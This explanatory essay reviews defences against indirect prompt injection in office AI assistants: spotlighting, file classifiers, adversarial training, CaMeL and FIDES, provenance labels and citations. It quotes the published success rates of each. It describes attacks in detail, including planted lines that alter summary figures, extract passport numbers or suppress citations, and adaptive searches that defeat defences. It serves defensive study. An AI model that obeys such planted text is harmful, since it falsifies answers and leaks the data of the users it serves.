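Planted instructions work because the model receives the user's request and the file's text in one stream. Microsoft researchers tried to show the model where the file begins and ends by changing the file's text before the model reads it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of this method, each with an instruction to the model not to obey anything in the changed text.

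- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a symbol, so a line of a sales report becomes "North^region,^fourth^quarter".
- Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like an ordinary request.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 artificial documents. Each contained a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword, which made successes easy to count. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, the attack worked in roughly 50 to 60 per cent of cases. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not harm the model's performance on four standard language tests, but encoding made it much worse, so the researchers recommended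 encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The newest models tested date from June 2023, and an attack that replaces a summary with a single keyword is easy to notice, like the poem in Google Slides. The researchers warned that an attacker who learned the system's instructions could easily defeat delimiting. A year later, Google's researchers tested a version of spotlighting on Gemini 2.0 and found it only marginally effective against attack text that software had refined by trial and error.

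Spotlighting also conflicts with ordinary requests, such as asking the assistant to deal with the comments in a draft.

Marking a document as material to summarise does not protect against false content. Eve's false sales figures still reach the director when the model summarises her forged report. Alice's genuine report gets the same marks as the forgery, because both are files.

### Classifiers that screen files

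Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that label text in files and emails as safe or malicious when a user asks Gemini about them. Gemini leaves out any material that looks malicious and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if all of it looks malicious. The software also surrounds the content with reminders for the model to keep to the user's task, removes suspicious links from answers, and asks the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting a calendar event.

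Google was still introducing the classifiers in June 2025, and it does not state how many planted instructions they miss or harmless files they flag. The 99.9 per cent figure in the post is the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail blocks, not the classifiers' accuracy. Microsoft has a similar filter for what it calls cross-prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral list it among the protections that the EchoLeak attack bypassed in 2025.

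Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), at Google's AI laboratory, report more detailed results in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They tested four kinds of detector on Gemini 2.0, using an instruction planted in a calendar entry to try to extract the user's passport number. Overall, the detectors' performance was middling. One flagged text with high perplexity, the score that Zou and colleagues tried on false content. When the researchers set this detector to flag 1 per cent of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

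Two of the other detectors would probably respond differently to an altered summary. One checks the model's response against the retrieved text for signs that the model followed instructions in that text. It could in principle catch a summary produced by obeying an instruction to halve all figures. The other checks only whether the user's request explains the response. It would flag an email to a stranger, but it would probably miss a summary with halved revenue, which is still a plausible reply to a request for a summary. Shi and colleagues tested leaks, not altered figures, so neither prediction has experimental support.

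AgentSentry, a newer system, looks for the influence of planted text instead of its wording. Before an agent takes an action, the system reruns that step with a cleaned version of the outside content. If the agent would no longer take the action, the original content probably caused it, so the system removes the instructions and lets the agent continue. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentSentry* that no attacks succeeded in their main tests on AgentDojo with three models. The system raised false alarms on 2.06 to 5.15 per cent of harmless tasks.

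In that test, an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out an unauthorised action, so a false summary would not count. AgentSentry's cleaning step is also designed to keep evidence relevant to the task, so it would presumably leave in a false sales figure.

### One tampered file among 10,000

Even a small rate of false alarms is a problem when tampered files are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 files, one of which contains a planted instruction, and its filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean files. If the filter detects a share *s* of tampered files, the chance that a flagged file is really tampered with is

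P(tampered | flagged) = *s* / (*s* + 0.01 × 9,999)

If the filter detects every tampered file, it flags the one tampered file and about 100 clean ones, so a flagged file has about a 1 per cent chance of having been tampered with. An employee who spent five minutes on each flagged file would need more than eight hours to check them all. For half of the flagged files to be tampered ones, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

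Shi and colleagues call a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent high. AgentSentry's rates are per task, which makes them hard to compare, but the same percentages would produce about 200 to 500 false alarms in 10,000 files.

An office assistant doesn't usually wait for an employee to check flagged files. If it leaves them out, about 100 clean documents disappear from its answers. The filter would probably make most of its mistakes on templates, how-to guides and security training material, because these are full of commands. But if it wrongly excluded Alice's sales report and let through Eve's, which contains only false figures, the director would see only Eve's version. Eve achieved the same result against Copilot by planting an instruction to ignore other sources.

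If Eve has permission to edit Alice's report, she could also try to cause the error by adding text that makes the report look malicious. This resembles the attack in which she labelled her own file confidential and Copilot refused to answer. A notice naming the excluded file would help, because the director could then open it. Google states that Gemini in Workspace warns users when content has security risks and may then use only some of that content.

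### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the model to recognise planted instructions and carry on with the user's task. For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues generated a wide range of conversations in which an assistant reads emails, documents or calendar entries, and inserted attack text that had worked on an earlier model. They then produced responses in which the assistant completes the user's request and ignores the attacker's, and trained Gemini on the resulting examples.

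The first test used 1,799 prompts containing attacks that the researchers had developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against each model. TAP and Actor Critic search for effective wording in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces strings of seemingly random characters. The table shows how often the best attack from each method extracted a passport number.

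| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TAP** | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| **Actor Critic** | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| **Beam Search** | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 47 percentage points. It worked best against random characters, which few people would write in a business document. TAP still succeeded almost every time in the calendar test, where the attack used a tool that the researchers had left out of the training examples. The researchers write that without this second round of tests, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was much more robust than it was.

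Following the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 6.2 per cent. With the warning alone, the rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8 per cent. The warning suits this test well because the attacker wants private information, but an attack that alters the figures in a summary need not reveal any. The researchers tested the model without the other protections in Google's products, so the rates do not show how often an attack would have worked on a Workspace customer.

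Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, show how the risk grows when an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes results from tests of the model as a programming agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be over 99 per cent. The lower figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was vulnerable to others. An employee who can rehearse attacks on the company's own assistant is well placed to find one that works.

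A model that resists leaks may still give altered answers. Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained to resist prompt injection, but in Gong and colleagues' tests it gave the attacker's wrong answer far more often than it gave unrelated output. Developers could add such cases to the training examples, with a faithful summary as the correct response. This would not work for a file containing only false content, such as Eve's report, because a faithful summary would repeat her false figures.

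### Separating the plan from the file's text

Another approach is to accept that some planted instructions will succeed and to limit what they can affect. Willison proposed the basic design, which uses two models (summarised in Garby and colleagues, 2026, *The LLMbda Calculus*). The privileged model plans the work and operates the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and returns values.

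If the sales director asks an assistant to summarise the sales reports and email the summary to Alice, the privileged model makes a plan from that request alone. The plan is to find the reports, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to Alice. A planted instruction to send the summary to a competitor reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. But the quarantined model also writes the summary, so a planted instruction to understate the North region's sales could still work.

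CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from and who may read it. An ordinary program checks these records before the agent uses a tool, so an attacker cannot override the check with written instructions. According to Narisetty and colleagues, no attack within CaMeL's declared scope succeeded on AgentDojo. An agent using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and processed almost three times as much text.

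Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly chose not to defend against attacks that change only text. They add that defences of this kind do not stop a tampered document from producing a misleading summary. This is the main limit of an otherwise strong approach, because many attacks on office assistants aim to change the answer.

Microsoft's FIDES has the same gap. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data, which can record who may have written it and who may read it. When the agent combines text from files *A* and *B*, it combines the labels as well:

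writers(*A* + *B*) = writers(*A*) ∪ writers(*B*)

readers(*A* + *B*) = readers(*A*) ∩ readers(*B*)

If only Alice can edit one report and only Eve can edit another, both are possible writers of the combined text. If Alice, Bob and Eve may read one file but only Bob may read another, only Bob may read the combined text.

FIDES checks these labels before any action classed as consequential, such as sending a message, and blocks the action if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it. To avoid blocking too many actions, it gives the planning model a placeholder instead of the untrusted text. If planning requires information from the text, the quarantined model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which makes it hard for a planted instruction to get through.

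The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES. With the same checks, the basic agent also stopped every attack, but it then completed far fewer tasks in three of the four settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
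| **Basic, no checks** | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| **Basic, with checks** | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| **FIDES, with checks** | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES scored 16 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent on office work, and the gap was much larger in banking and Slack, the workplace chat app. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are designed to prevent. Results improved with a stronger model, o1, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with the placeholders.

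AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers discounted these after inspecting them and reported zero. Across all the agents they tested, the discounted attacks included some that changed text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Their standard policy treats replies to the user as inconsequential, and they acknowledge that a line planted in an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

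Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter policy for cases where this matters, which also requires the content to come from trusted sources. In a shared folder, that could block most of what the assistant is for. If 40 colleagues can edit a budget, any of them could affect a summary based on it, so the assistant would have to refuse unless the company trusted all 40. If the company did trust them all, the policy would not stop Eve. In one example, the researchers label everything in a corporate database as trusted, and that rule would also cover her forged report.

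Labels must also be correct. Garby and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only where data is tracked, and Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabelled data as trusted. Some tasks require the assistant to act on untrusted data, such as reading an email and adding any meeting it proposes to the calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

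Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, also ran a small test of Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about permitted tools and inputs. On a small model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded no more often, at 2.6 per cent. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45 to 27 per cent. None of the attacks on office tasks succeeded, even without Progent. In the example the researchers examined, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments, and the model ignored a planted request to send an email. This is little evidence of how it would have responded to a planted request to change the summary itself.

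### Why two fixes did not stop the Word attack

Attackers who change their text to suit a defence have repeatedly defeated protections that did well in fixed tests, including most of the 12 published defences that Narisetty and colleagues reviewed. Likewise, Microsoft's first fix for the Word attack stopped Måløy's original wording but not his next version.

A fix aimed at one wording of an attack does not address other wordings that could have the same effect. Suppose each new wording has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the fix. An attacker would need 20 attempts on average to find one that works, and would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 60. Anyone with a Copilot subscription can make those attempts in private, and the victim would receive only the successful wording.

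Microsoft's second fix was to upgrade to a newer model. A new model can change how often planted instructions succeed, but it still receives the file's text in the same stream as the user's request. A model that follows instructions more accurately may also do so with planted ones. Shi and colleagues occasionally saw this in successive versions of Gemini and advise against assuming that a more capable model is more secure.

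The planted text in the Word attack was also hard to tell apart from a legitimate instruction. It directed Copilot to change the report it was already writing and presented the copied text as a way of tracking sources. Users sometimes want Copilot to follow directions in a source document, such as a template for presenting figures. Separating the plan from the data would probably not have helped either, because the user had asked Copilot to write the report and the attack changed only the report's contents.

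Måløy stated at publication that nothing customers could do would fully prevent the attack.

Ordinary software could still catch the halved revenue by comparing every figure in a draft with the figures in its sources and listing those that do not match. It would also flag legitimate totals and percentages that Copilot had calculated, unless it could repeat the calculations. It would miss Eve's false figures, because they match her report.

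### Sharing, outside files and indexing

Tighter sharing permissions can work against both planted instructions and false content, because permissions apply to a file regardless of what it contains. But restricting who can edit finished reports is not enough, because an attacker can add a separate file, as in the Google Drive test.

The assistant would therefore have to answer important questions only from a closed collection of documents, as Sancho recommended after ConfusedPilot. If the sales director's assistant took revenue figures only from a folder that five people in finance can write to, Eve could not change or add files there. The assistant's answers would then leave out drafts, chat messages and regional reports that might contain newer information. A dishonest member of the finance team could still tamper with the folder, and an honest one could unknowingly save a report there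 into which Copilot had copied planted text.

Limits on outside files work best at the moment of sharing. Google advises users to be careful with files in Drive from people they do not know. But once an employee has downloaded an outside market analysis and saved it in a project folder, the assistant may treat it as an internal file. Keeping such files in a folder that the assistant does not search would stop it from finding them on its own, but a recruiter who opened an applicant's CV and asked for a summary would still expose the assistant to any instructions in it.

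Faster re-indexing helps only after somebody has found and removed the tampered text. In the 2024 tests, Copilot stopped using deleted files within about three minutes. So in a real case, most of the delay would probably come before the deletion, while nobody suspects the file.

### Provenance labels

Labels like those in FIDES could help with copied text if they stayed attached to documents. In the earlier example of two quarterly reports, the first draws on a tampered market analysis and the second draws on the first. Under the rule for combining writers, the first report would list the outside author of the market analysis as well as the finance department. The second would inherit that list, so an investigator would see that outside text had influenced it. Without such a label, the second report appears entirely internal.

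The drawback of listing every possible writer is that the lists only grow. If a quarterly report uses 20 files and next year's plan uses four such reports, the plan could list hundreds of possible writers. After a few rounds of drafting, most documents in the company might have an outside author somewhere in their history, and a warning about outside text would appear on nearly all of them. A record of which source supplied each figure would be more useful than a list for the whole document, but the assistant would have to produce it reliably.

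A correct label on Eve's report would help a director who knows that Alice is responsible for the figures, but it would not help if only Eve had reported them.

### Citations, warnings and readers

Readers have to make the final check of a citation themselves, and the available evidence suggests that few do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI assistants and judge their accuracy, and recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5.

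The students had been told to assess accuracy, so people who simply want an answer might check even less. But the students were answering general questions, such as why leaves change colour, and had nothing to lose from a mistake. A finance director preparing for a board meeting has more reason to open a source. The study was small and used answers that nobody had manipulated, so it does not measure how often people would notice an attack.

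Citations can increase trust in a wrong answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which people became more confident when an AI answer came with sources. Those who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the answer, but some still relied on it too much.

What a reader learns from opening a source also depends on the attack.

| What the attacker did | What the cited file shows | What the reader could discover |
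|---|---|---|
| **Wrote a report with false figures** | The same false figures | Who wrote the report, but not that it is false |
| **Told the assistant to ignore other reports** | The same false figures | The planted line, if it is visible |
| **Told the assistant to halve figures in a draft** | The correct figures | That the draft is wrong |
| **Told the assistant to omit the citation** | No file to open | Only that the source is missing |

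In the first two cases, a careful reader who follows the link may trust the answer more. To find the error, the director would have to look for a second report that the answer did not mention.

Warnings require less effort from the reader, but they appear only if the software detects something. Google shows a yellow banner in Docs when it has removed a response because of suspicious content, with a link to an explanation. False content would not trigger the banner. If the filter had the 1 per cent false alarm rate in the earlier example, users would see about 100 unnecessary warnings for each real one, and might learn to ignore them. Google asks users to confirm actions such as deleting events, but an assistant does not normally ask permission to give a summary.

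A better design might put the evidence in the answer itself. *When Should I Trust This?* cites research in which people engaged more with sources when a drop-down panel showed the relevant evidence than when they had to follow a link. An office assistant could show the original line from the accounts beside each figure in a draft, so that the reader would see $8.0 million next to $4.0 million. The panel would not expose Eve's forged report, because both figures would be $1.1 million, unless the assistant also showed the figure from Alice's report.
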